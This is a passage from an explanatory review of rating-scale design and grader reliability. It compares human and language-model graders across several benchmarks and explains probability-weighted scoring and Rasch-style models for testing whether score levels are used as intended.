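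Nagl and colleagues compare this spread with Hufeld's 2024 study of German law exams, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' answers from 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart, and 42% of grades fell within one point of the answer's mean. On the same scale, the benchmark's three reviewers were 5.2 points apart. Nagl and colleagues consider the two spreads comparable, but 23 grades would normally span a much wider range than three. If grades for an answer are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviations are about 1.7 points for Hufeld's graders and 3.1 for the benchmark's reviewers. The benchmark's reviewers therefore disagreed much more, perhaps because their cases were harder.

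### Raising agreement without changing the number of levels

Describing the levels in writing is an easy way to improve agreement. Kocmi and colleagues report that WMT raised agreement in direct assessment when it added more descriptive labels to the 0 to 100 scale in 2022. The graders of the physics plots also had short descriptions of features they could check on the page. A 5 needed sensible axes, units and labels, and a 0 was blank, irrelevant or unreadable.

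Example answers give graders a common reference, as the fixed sentence did in magnitude estimation. None of these studies isolated the effect of examples on human graders, so its size is uncertain.

The evidence on training is also indirect, and it isn't encouraging. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals experienced in error marking, who marked only 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's professionals had marked 3.37 in the same material. Both groups knew the method but had very different ideas of what counted as an error. Training probably has to include marking the same examples and discussing the differences, as well as learning the rules.

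Another approach is to replace one overall score with many yes-or-no criteria. Suppose a grader checks a flood report against 20 criteria, such as whether it names every flooded district, and judges each one correctly 90% of the time. The number of criteria met gives a score from 0 to 20, though the grader never chose between more than two options. If a report truly meets T criteria, its score averages

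0.9T + 0.1(20 − T) = 2 + 0.8T

The mistakes add a variance of 20 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.8. If T has a standard deviation of 4 across reports, the differences between reports add a variance of 0.8² × 4², or 10.2. The reliability of the total is then 10.2 / 12.0, or 0.85.

This result assumes that the mistakes are independent. A grader who misunderstands the report may get many criteria wrong together. If the mistakes on any two criteria correlate at 0.2, the combined variance of all the mistakes rises to 8.6 and reliability falls to 0.54. Strict and lenient graders also differ in when they answer yes, just as translators differed over what counted as an error.

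Splitting a score helps less when each part still calls for broad judgment. The legal reviewers scored ten criteria, but these included quality of argument and depth of analysis, worth up to 15 and 10 points. A checklist also ignores any quality that its designer left out. Novikova and colleagues asked workers to tick one box if a text missed required information and another if it added information. The two boxes produced different rankings of the systems, so the result of a checklist with only one box would have depended on which one the designer included.

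### Agreement from a shared bias

Raters may agree because they make the same mistake. One of the human translations that Freitag and colleagues tested was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed as much of the wording and sentence structure as they could. WMT's raters, a mixture of researchers and translators who scored from 0 to 100, ranked it last of the ten translations. The crowd workers, who scored from 0 to 6, ranked it fifth, and the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation.

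Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, collecting more ratings from the same crowd would have made the paraphrase's low ranking look more certain. The problem was found only when professional translators judged the same texts. They could share biases too, such as a preference for the way their colleagues write.

Planting mistakes in translations tests raters without relying on anyone's taste. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, and their raters scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases. This crude check can catch inattentive raters, but it wouldn't detect a preference for literal translations that all the raters shared.

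## Experiments on the scales given to automated graders

An automated grader, unlike a person, doesn't remember its answers between separate requests, so researchers can ask it for the same judgment on many scales without one answer influencing the next. Researchers can also often read the probability the model gave each possible score, which they can't do with a person. But models react to small changes in wording, and changing the scale always changes the wording of the request.

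### The same 150 items on three ranges

Li and colleagues compared ratings from six language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral 7B) with ratings from twelve graduate students. They used 25 items from each of six benchmarks (published test sets). Raters judged how similar two sentences were in meaning, how toxic a text was, how sound a moral choice was, how truthful an answer was, how well a summary covered an article, and how well a chatbot had answered two linked questions. Every rater scored all 150 items on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the three scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart.

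For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores and the models' scores. They then used the absolute-agreement ICC to measure how well the two averages agreed.

| Scale | Reliability of the students' average | Reliability of the models' average | Agreement between the two averages | Typical gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
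| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models match people best on the 0 to 5 scale. They allowed fractions on every scale to separate the effect of the range of numbers from the effect of the number of options. The instructions for the chatbot answers, for example, allowed scores with one decimal place, which makes 51 options from 0 to 5. The experiment therefore tests the range and doesn't show that fewer levels are better.

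The order of the results is also odd, because the middle scale did worst. If finer scales made graders less accurate, 0 to 100 should have come last, and if they made graders more accurate, it should have come first.

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 150 items, correlations of this size have a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so the difference between 0.853 and 0.840 could easily be chance. The difference between 0.853 and 0.805 is harder to judge, because the same items appear on both scales and some of the error cancels out. Li and colleagues also reran two of the models at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the results give some idea of the noise. On the 0 to 100 scale, Gemini's agreement with the students was 0.704 at one setting and 0.784 at the next. This difference is larger than any between scales in the table,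 although a single model's scores are noisier than an average of six.

The low result for 0 to 10 seems to come mostly from the human raters. The models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two. Among the students, the reliability of the six men's average fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, and was 0.898 on the 0 to 100 scale. The women's barely changed, at 0.933, 0.932 and 0.920 on the same three scales. One or two men who used the 0 to 10 scale unusually could have caused the drop, and another dozen students might not show it.

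The best scale also varied by benchmark and by grader model. The 0 to 5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 100 did best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for chatbot answers. Gemini and Mistral agreed most closely with the students on the 0 to 100 scale. With only 25 items per benchmark, most of these differences are too small to interpret.

### The grader matters more than the range

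The average score from six models or twelve people can be reliable even when a single grader is not. For the two benchmarks that call for the broadest judgment, the table below uses the reliability of each group's average to calculate the reliability of a single member.

| Items and rater | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one student | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Summaries, one model | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
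| Chatbot answers, one student | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Chatbot answers, one model | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The students did better with a wider range on summaries but worse with it on chatbot answers, so the range had no consistent effect on them, and it hardly affected the models. On every scale, a model picked at random from the six was less reliable than a student picked at random, partly because the models differ greatly in ability and in how strictly they mark. For judgments like these, replacing a weak grader or averaging several will improve reliability far more than changing the range.

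Li and colleagues also had each model score all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks on all three scales, then converted the scores to a range of 0 to 1. If changing the scale changed only the units, a model's three sets of scores would agree almost perfectly. The average ICC across scales was about 0.95 for toxicity and 0.96 for moral choices, but 0.74 for chatbot answers, where models ranged from 0.48 (Mistral) to 0.87 (Llama).

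Some of that inconsistency comes from random sampling: the models ran at a temperature of 1, so they would not have repeated all their scores even on the same scale. Li and colleagues report no such repeat runs, so the effect of sampling can't be separated from the effect of the scale. Either way, a chatbot answer that got 7 out of 10 in one experiment can't safely be compared with one that got 70 out of 100 in another, even if the same model graded both.

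### Scores that bunch on a few numbers

A grader may leave most of the options on its scale unused. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of chatbot responses with the better response in each pair labelled. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored each response on its own, once from 1 to 9 and once from 1 to 99.

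GPT-4o gave both responses in a pair the same score 17% of the time with nine options and 20% of the time with 99. If its scores had spread evenly over the options, ties would have become about eleven times rarer. Llama's ties fell only from 35% to 24%. If a grader used just five numbers, each equally often, two independent scores would match 20% of the time. GPT-4o probably used more than five, because the responses in a pair answer the same request and are often similar, but it clearly used a few numbers much more often than the rest.

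Instructions can also push scores towards one end of the scale. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six language models graded plans in which an AI system calls a series of software tools, for instance to check whether a bank transaction looks unusual. They scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as whether it used the right tools in a sensible order. The graders had instructions to give 1 unless they saw a clear fault.

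Any two graders gave the same verdict 79% of the time on average when they could see a correct plan for comparison, and 93% of the time when they couldn't. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise to graders falling back on 1, not to better judgment. Kappa also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56, so correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem. Verma and colleagues then changed the instruction to make 0.5 the default, and found that the old default had given poor plans undeserved credit. On hard tasks without a correct plan to consult, the change brought verdicts closer to those of a rule-based program by 5.6 percentage points for plans from the weakest system, but by at most 1 point for plans from the three strongest.

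Bunching matters most when a scale has to separate the best systems. If nearly all their work gets the top score, adding levels in the middle does not help, and adding levels at the top helps only if the grader uses them.

### Averaging over the scores a model might have given

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write. A grading program normally keeps only the score that the model writes. Several researchers have proposed using the probabilities as well. The procedure has four steps:

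1. Ask for a score straight away, so that the next token is the score.
2. Read the probability of each permitted score and ignore all other tokens.
3. Divide these probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results.

Suppose an automated grader scores two flood reports from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
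|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Second report | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The most likely score is 4 for both, so the usual method declares a tie. The weighted averages are

first report: 0.10 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.7

second report: 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.2

The second report now scores half a level higher than the first. The model read the reports the same way in both cases, and the average only keeps information that the single score discards.

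Step 3 can change the result. If the grader gave a 10% probability to starting its answer with a word instead of a number, omitting this step would lower the second report's score from 4.2 to 0.9 × 4.2, or 3.78, for a reason unrelated to its quality. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier method, G-Eval, for leaving this step out.

Their formula, as printed, takes the exponential of each probability before dividing by the total. This would pull every average towards the middle of the scale, giving the two flood reports 3.14 and 3.24. But the accompanying text describes ordinary rescaling from logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities, which would give 3.7 and 4.2.

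When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, an organisation can ask for the score many times and average the answers. This approaches the same result if the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1. With twenty answers per report, the half-level gap in the example would be about twice its standard error. Averaging reduces the randomness in the score but doesn't correct the model's biases.

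### Whether the decimals track quality

Wang and colleagues tested the weighted average on four graders: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for grading. They counted how often the grader's scores favoured the better response in a pair, with half a point for a tie. They also varied whether the grader scored responses singly or in pairs and whether it wrote an explanation before scoring. The weighted average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

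They also varied the number of options, so their experiment tests its effect more directly than the one by Li and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when graders scored one response at a time without first giving an explanation.

| Grader | Score used | 9 options | 99 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | Weighted average | 88.0% | 86.7% |
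| GPT-4o | Weighted average, rounded to an option | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most likely | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weighted average | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weighted average, rounded to an option | 75.0% | 78.5% |

Asking for a score out of 99 instead of 9 didn't make either grader's weighted average more accurate, and GPT-4o's got slightly worse. Rounding the average reduced accuracy by 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 4.3 for Llama with nine options, but by less than a point with 99. So the graders' weighted averages contained distinctions finer than nine levels, but nine options were enough to capture them if the averages weren't rounded.

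Nearly all the benefit of the weighted average comes from breaking ties. In the 17% of pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal, the weighted average favoured the better response 72% of the time. Ties would otherwise be scored as 50% accurate, so breaking them adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, by the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. The decimals therefore track quality well enough to beat chance by a wide margin.

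The averages are useful only up to a certain precision. With 99 options, GPT-4o's averages rounded to the same whole number in 3% of pairs. In those pairs, the decimals picked the better response 53% of the time, which is not distinguishable from guessing with only about 90 pairs. A difference of less than one point between GPT-4o's averages on this scale is therefore close to meaningless. For Llama, the decimals picked the better response in 61% of its own tied pairs.

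The weighted average also mixes the report's quality with the grader's uncertainty. A grader that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce an average of 3.0. For a report that deserves the top score, uncertainty can only lower the average, because there is no higher score to balance the lower ones. Such a report may lose half a point because its subject is obscure or its format is unfamiliar.

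If a grader's uncertainty mostly added noise to its average scores, correcting for it should help a lot. Wang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each average that grew with the probability of scores well below it. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. The probability a model gives to low scores therefore seems to contain a little information about whether a response is bad, but the gains are too small to settle how much of an individual decimal reflects quality.

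The spread of the probabilities is not a margin of error. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring, the typical spread shrank from about 0.8 of a level to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Writing the explanation had committed the model to one judgment, but its accuracy with the weighted average fell slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%. An organisation that wants a margin of error needs to compare the grader's scores with other evidence of quality.

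### More options in direct comparisons

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of possible verdicts when graders compared two responses directly. With two options, the grader had to name a winner. A third option allowed a tie, and five options distinguished a clear win from a narrow one. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the probabilities to cancel any preference for the response that came first.

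| Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench | 2 verdicts | 3 verdicts | 5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation first | 74.2% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Without an explanation | 68.6% | 66.3% | 58.5% |

Extra options made one grader, Llama 3.1 8B, less accurate by up to 10 points. This is some of the clearest evidence for the effect that Sun and colleagues assumed in their simulations, though the model is small and was already struggling with the task. Wang and colleagues found that two verdicts worked best overall, and they recommend comparing responses side by side only for large models. Without explanations, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when comparing responses side by side and 88.0% when scoring them singly. Llama did much better scoring them singly, at 79.3%, perhaps because a weak grader confuses the two responses.

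### Fewer contradictions, but partly by definition

*TrustJudge* reports that the weighted average also reduces contradictions, in which a grader scores one response higher than another but prefers the other in a direct comparison. Its method asks the grader for scores on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and takes their weighted average. In a test on 10,800 pairs of responses to 580 questions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, the share of pairs with a contradiction fell from 23.3% with ordinary 1–5 scores to 14.9% with this method.

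This fall is hard to interpret because two equal scores also count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner. If this happened in 20 of 100 pairs, adding a random decimal to every score would break those ties, and about half would then agree with the comparison by chance, leaving 10 conflicts. Random decimals could therefore produce the whole reported drop of 8.4 points if such ties made up about 17% of pairs. GPT-4o gave tied scores that often in the experiment by Wang, Zhang and Choi, where it had nine options instead of five.

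The method very likely does better than random decimals, since the tie-breaking results show that the probabilities contain real information. But a count of contradictions can't establish this, and neither can the argument in *TrustJudge* that finer scales preserve more entropy. Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable the scores are, so pure noise also has high entropy. Accuracy figures are better evidence. *TrustJudge* reports that exact matches with the correct verdict rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points, but this was for its separate method for direct comparisons, so it is weak evidence about decimals in single scores.

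The paper's advice on ties is more cautious than its case for fine scores. By default, the method treats any difference between two averages as a win, but the paper recommends counting two responses as equal when their averages are within a small tolerance of each other. Choosing that tolerance is the same problem as choosing the distance between levels.

The graders in this test ranged from models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Both experiments on weighted averages therefore used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. Scores from those newer models may support finer distinctions or cluster at different points on the scale.

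### Merging levels after the grading

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) gives its automated grader just three options, 0, 1 and 2, because of a result from ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of AI meeting assistants in which GPT-4 marked answers out of 10. According to the paper, comparison with human scores showed only three distinct groups, marks of 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10, so an answer GPT-4 marked 9 was not reliably better than one it marked 6.

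That step confuses the number of levels a grader can tell apart with the number of options to offer. The three groups were 2, 3 and 5 points wide, and a grader given only three options may put the boundaries elsewhere. Perez Tapia and colleagues could have checked where the boundaries fell by keeping the ten-point form and merging the marks afterwards. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its three groups are a poor guide to what a current grader can do.

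Merging levels has its own risks. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how badly a chatbot had misused its stored memories of a user, then counted any score of 3 or more as a failure. A grader could often confuse 4 and 5 without changing the published failure rate, but confusing 2 and 3 could change it. With this kind of cutoff, agreement on whether a score is below 3 matters more than agreement over the whole scale.

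Verma and colleagues found that merging levels can change how the graders rank. They scored six graders by how close their verdicts of 0, 0.5 or 1 came to those of the rule-based program, then merged the three verdicts into two. The rankings before and after merging were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. The researchers took this as a reason to keep three levels.

Much of the change comes from the merging rule. Verma and colleagues turned a grader's 0.5 into a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and into a 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 counted as correct. Under the original scoring, a 0.5 loses half a point when the program gives a 0 or a 1, so a grader should gain about half its share of 0.5 verdicts from merging. GPT-OSS-20B used 0.5 for 26.5% of its verdicts and gained 13.0 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it for 18.6% and gained 9.2 (before rounding).

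The last column below shows the results if only half the middle verdicts were right, as expected from coin flips.

| Grader | Three verdicts | Share of middle verdicts | Two verdicts, middle always right | Two verdicts, middle right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 15.2% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 14.0% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 18.6% | 94.7% | 85.4% |
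| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 28.2% | 96.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 26.5% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 12.2% | 90.0% | 83.9% |

With the coin toss, the top three graders are the same as before merging, and the rank correlation with the original order is 0.71. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4, which led under the published rule, fall to the bottom half.

The rule may not be the full explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B gave a 0 or a 1, it was right about 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right about 95% of the time, the two highest rates among the six graders. But more than a quarter of their verdicts were 0.5, and those were probably the hard cases. A fair test would give the graders the same plans again with only 0 and 1 as options, so that the doubtful cases were also graded one way or the other.

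The middle level, 0.5, causes most of the disagreement between graders. Verma and colleagues examined the pairs of graders that agreed most and least, and found that at least one grader had given a 0.5 in about 95% of the disagreements. The instructions reserved 0.5 for "minor" faults, and graders can easily interpret "minor" differently.

### When pass or fail doesn't help

A scale with two levels prevents such disputes, but it can't help a grader that misses the faults. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts with doctoral-level training marked proofs that five AI systems had written for 272 university mathematics problems. The experts used six marks: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Proofs with at least 0.9 passed. Seven language models then graded the same proofs, among them Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. These models are newer than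 most graders in the other experiments, but older than the strongest models of late 2026.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share passed among those the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

Of every 100 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed. These mistakes partly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate was only slightly higher than the experts'.

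Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that the partial marks might be encouraging leniency, so they also asked the models for a strict pass or fail. The same pattern remained, as it would if the models were not noticing gaps in the proofs, and the researchers concluded that the division into levels was not the cause.

More detailed instructions didn't help either. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under a general marking scheme and at 0.67 under one that added a penalty for using advanced theorems without proof. The experts had used the general scheme, so there was little reason to expect the added rule to improve the correlation. But the small change suggests that the model mostly didn't apply the rule. Two other graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), while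 GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

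## Statistical models that test whether each level is used as intended

Agreement figures and correlations describe a scale as a whole, so they can be high even if graders almost never choose level 3, or if a report needs hardly any improvement to move from 3 to 4. Researchers can find such problems by fitting a statistical model to ratings they already have. The model estimates how good each report is, how strict each grader is, and how good a report has to be before graders prefer each level to the one below.

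### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch tradition, which also produced the strata formula, has a model for this purpose. If P(k) is the probability that a grader gives level k, then

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = report quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

The terms are in logits, the unit of log odds. One extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher level by about 2.7.

- Item difficulty covers scales with several questions. If graders score clarity and sourcing separately, and good marks for sourcing are harder to get, sourcing is the more difficult item.
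- Rater severity lowers the odds of every higher level equally.
- Threshold k is the point at which levels k−1 and k are equally likely, after allowing for difficulty and severity.

Suppose a flood report has a quality of 2.0, sourcing has a difficulty of 0.5 and the grader has a severity of 0.5. Subtracting the difficulty and severity from the quality gives 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Let the thresholds for levels 2 to 5 be −3, −1, 1 and 3. The log odds of level 4 over level 3 are 1.0 − 1 = 0, so the two are equally likely. The log odds of level 5 over level 4 are 1.0 − 3 = −2, so level 5 is about a seventh as likely as level 4. The table gives the probabilities of all five levels for this grader and for one who is one logit stricter.

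| Grader's severity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% | 3.0 |

Each grader can read only some of the reports, but the graders' batches must overlap. Otherwise the model cannot distinguish a strict grader from one who received weak reports.

### Thresholds out of order

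Swapping the middle two thresholds makes them −3, 1, −1, 3, an example used in the online note *ordered categories disordered thresholds* (2014). For the stricter grader, the probability of level 3 then falls from 56% to 15%, while levels 2 and 4 rise to 41% each. Level 3 is no longer the most likely score for any report, however good or bad. Psychometricians call such thresholds disordered.

The equation shows exactly when this happens. Subtracting the log odds for one step from those for the step below cancels quality, difficulty and severity, which leaves

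P(k)² / (P(k−1) × P(k+1)) = exp(threshold k+1 − threshold k)

The thresholds on either side of a level are therefore out of order when the square of the level's probability is smaller than the product of its neighbours' probabilities. They are out of order in the example, because 0.15² is 0.02 and 0.41 × 0.41 is 0.17.

The usual repair for a level that is not used as intended is to merge it with a neighbour and refit the model. Colvin and Gorgun followed the psychometrician John Linacre's guidelines: each level should have at least ten ratings, thresholds should be 1.4 to 5 logits apart, and each level should be the most likely one somewhere along the scale. One option failed the last test on the six-option form of their self-esteem questionnaire, and three failed it on the eight-option form. They merged both forms down to four levels, though the eight-option form took several attempts. After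 merging, the answers correlated slightly more strongly with outside measures.

### Whether disorder means that a level has failed

David Andrich, who published a rating-scale version of the Rasch model in 1978, regards disordered thresholds as evidence that the levels do not work as intended. He derives the model from separate yes-or-no judgments, one at each threshold. For example, one examiner might decide whether essays deserve at least a pass, and another whether they deserve at least a credit, the next grade up. If an essay had to be better to have an even chance of a pass than to have an even chance of a credit, the two standards would contradict the order of the grades. Andrich therefore treats the order of the thresholds as a hypothesis that ratings can refute.

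Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, argue that disordered thresholds may only mean that a level is rarely used. The 2014 note makes a similar point by comparing levels to the rings of an archery target. If one ring is barely wider than the ring inside it, few arrows land between the two, but the inner ring is still harder to hit.

The algebra supports Adams and colleagues' view that the levels remain in order even when the thresholds are disordered. Whatever the thresholds, each extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of level 3 over level 2 by 2.7, so reports at level 3 are still better, on average, than reports at level 2. When the thresholds are disordered, merging levels 2 and 3 still discards 11% of the statistical information that a rating carries about the quality of a report in the middle of the example scale, compared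 with 30% when the thresholds are in order.

"Rarely used" also has to be judged relative to the neighbouring levels. In Colvin and Gorgun's six-option form, option 4 was never the most likely answer, yet it received 14% of all answers, more than any of options 1, 2 and 3, while option 5 received 25%. In the eight-option form, the average position of the people who chose each option still rose steadily from 1 to 8, including at the three options that failed.

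That average tests more directly whether levels are in the right order. In an example from Winsteps' *Disordered rating or partial credit structures (Categories or Rasch-Andrich thresholds)*, Linacre deliberately scrambled the levels in a set of ratings, and the averages came out of order.

The right response to disordered thresholds on a capability scale depends on what the levels are for. If level 3 triggers extra safety tests, but graders choose it only 15% of the time for work that fits its description, the description needs rewriting. If someone will only average the scores, merging levels loses information for little benefit. Merging levels until the thresholds are in order always produces ordered thresholds, so that result is no evidence that the merged levels are the right ones.

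### Nine language models on a hate-speech questionnaire

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the many-facet model to automated graders. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions. Most questions had five options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that a comment calls for violence. More than 11,000 people had already used the same questionnaire, and the analysis of their ratings merged options on eight of the ten questions.

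| Question about the comment | Levels kept for people | Models' thresholds with five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, respect | 5 | In order |
| Attacks or defends the group | 4 | In order |
| Insults | 4 | One step out of order |
| Humiliates | 3 | In order |
| Treats the group as inferior or superior | 2 | One step out of order |
| Dehumanizes, calls for violence, calls for mass killing | 2 | No clear order |

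The same five-option form therefore supported between two and five levels, depending on the question and who was answering. On the humiliation question, the models' ratings supported all five levels, while people's ratings supported three. But the thresholds describe the nine models as a group, so they can't show which models misused a level.

Agreement did not reveal the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol measured it on a separate set of 70 comments with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. The models' alpha was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanization, compared with 0.697 and 0.553 for people. The models' alpha was low only for mass killing, at 0.547. The models probably agreed as well as they did because most comments plainly do or don't call for violence. If two graders both gave 80 comments a 1 and the other 20 a 5, alpha would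 be a perfect 1 even though neither grader had used levels 2, 3 or 4.

All nine models chose the more hateful options more readily than the median person did. How readily they did so also depended on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options fell by almost half. The reversal had a statistically significant effect on four of the nine models.

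### The graded response model

Some researchers use a different equation, the graded response model. It gives the probability of scoring at least k:

P(level k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (quality − threshold k)))

The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the grader separates good work from bad. Suppose a is 2, the thresholds for levels 2 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a report has a quality of 1. Its chance of at least a 4 is 73% and its chance of a 5 is 27%, so its chance of exactly 4 is 46%. The thresholds have to be in increasing order, or some level would have a negative probability. If the grader rarely uses a level, the gap between its threshold and the next one is narrow. If the threshold for level 5 were 0.6, the report's chance of exactly 4 would be only 4%.

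Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used this model to test whether seven automated graders kept the same standard when the wording of their instructions changed slightly. Each grader scored texts or images under the original instructions and three altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. To pass on a criterion, a grader had to meet two conditions:

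- The spread of quality among items with the same score had to stay nearly constant across the four versions, with a standard deviation of at most 10% of its average.
- The estimated qualities had to have a reliability of at least 0.7.

GPT-4o passed on six of the 20 criteria, more than any other grader. Those six included the relevance and fluency of summaries and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on three and Qwen3-30B on none. No grader passed on any of the six image criteria, because small changes in wording altered their scores too much. However, the first condition is a noisy test because there were only four versions of the instructions.

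The image criteria also show that scores can be reliable without being valid. Reliability on these criteria ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest in the experiment, but the correlations between the graders' scores and people's ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a smaller gap of this kind when 17 small language models and eight people scored 1,600 summaries. The models' quality estimates had a reliability of 0.95 and the people's had 0.86, yet the two sets correlated at only 0.37. Their Rasch model forced the thresholds into order, so it could not have detected disordered thresholds either.

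Choi and colleagues point out that a model told to use a five-point scale may in effect use only three of the levels. If a grader gives only 3s, 4s and 5s, the ratings can't be used to estimate the thresholds for levels 2 and 3. Researchers should therefore count how often a grader uses each level before fitting any statistical model. This count would also reveal the bunching of scores described earlier.

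They also varied the number of levels for three criteria that graders had applied to chatbot replies. The table shows reliability averaged over the seven graders.

| Criterion | 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Going from three levels to five improved results on every criterion, but going from five to seven made little difference. The rounding formula predicts roughly this pattern for graders with little random error. However, the printed three-level instructions give the score range as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, so part of the gain may come from removing that contradiction. The comparison does not include agreement with people, so it does not show whether the finer scores were more accurate.

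### Twelve essay graders with different standards

Even perfectly ordered thresholds help little if each grader puts them in a different place. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how far apart automated graders are, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve language models from four companies each scored 977 essays three times. The essays were written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills, for a total out of 1,000.

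The graders correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56) but differed in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. This 219-point gap averages 44 points per skill, more than a whole step. The human marks came from online correction services and are an imperfect standard, but the gap between the two models doesn't depend on them.

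On four sets of English essays, the average marks of two trained human markers differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the graders' highest and lowest averages differed by 15% to 33%.

Repeating the request made scores more stable but hardly more accurate. Nine of the twelve graders already reached a reliability of 0.8 against their own repeated scores with a single call. Even the best grader came closer to the human marks than a second trained marker did on only one of the four sets of English essays.

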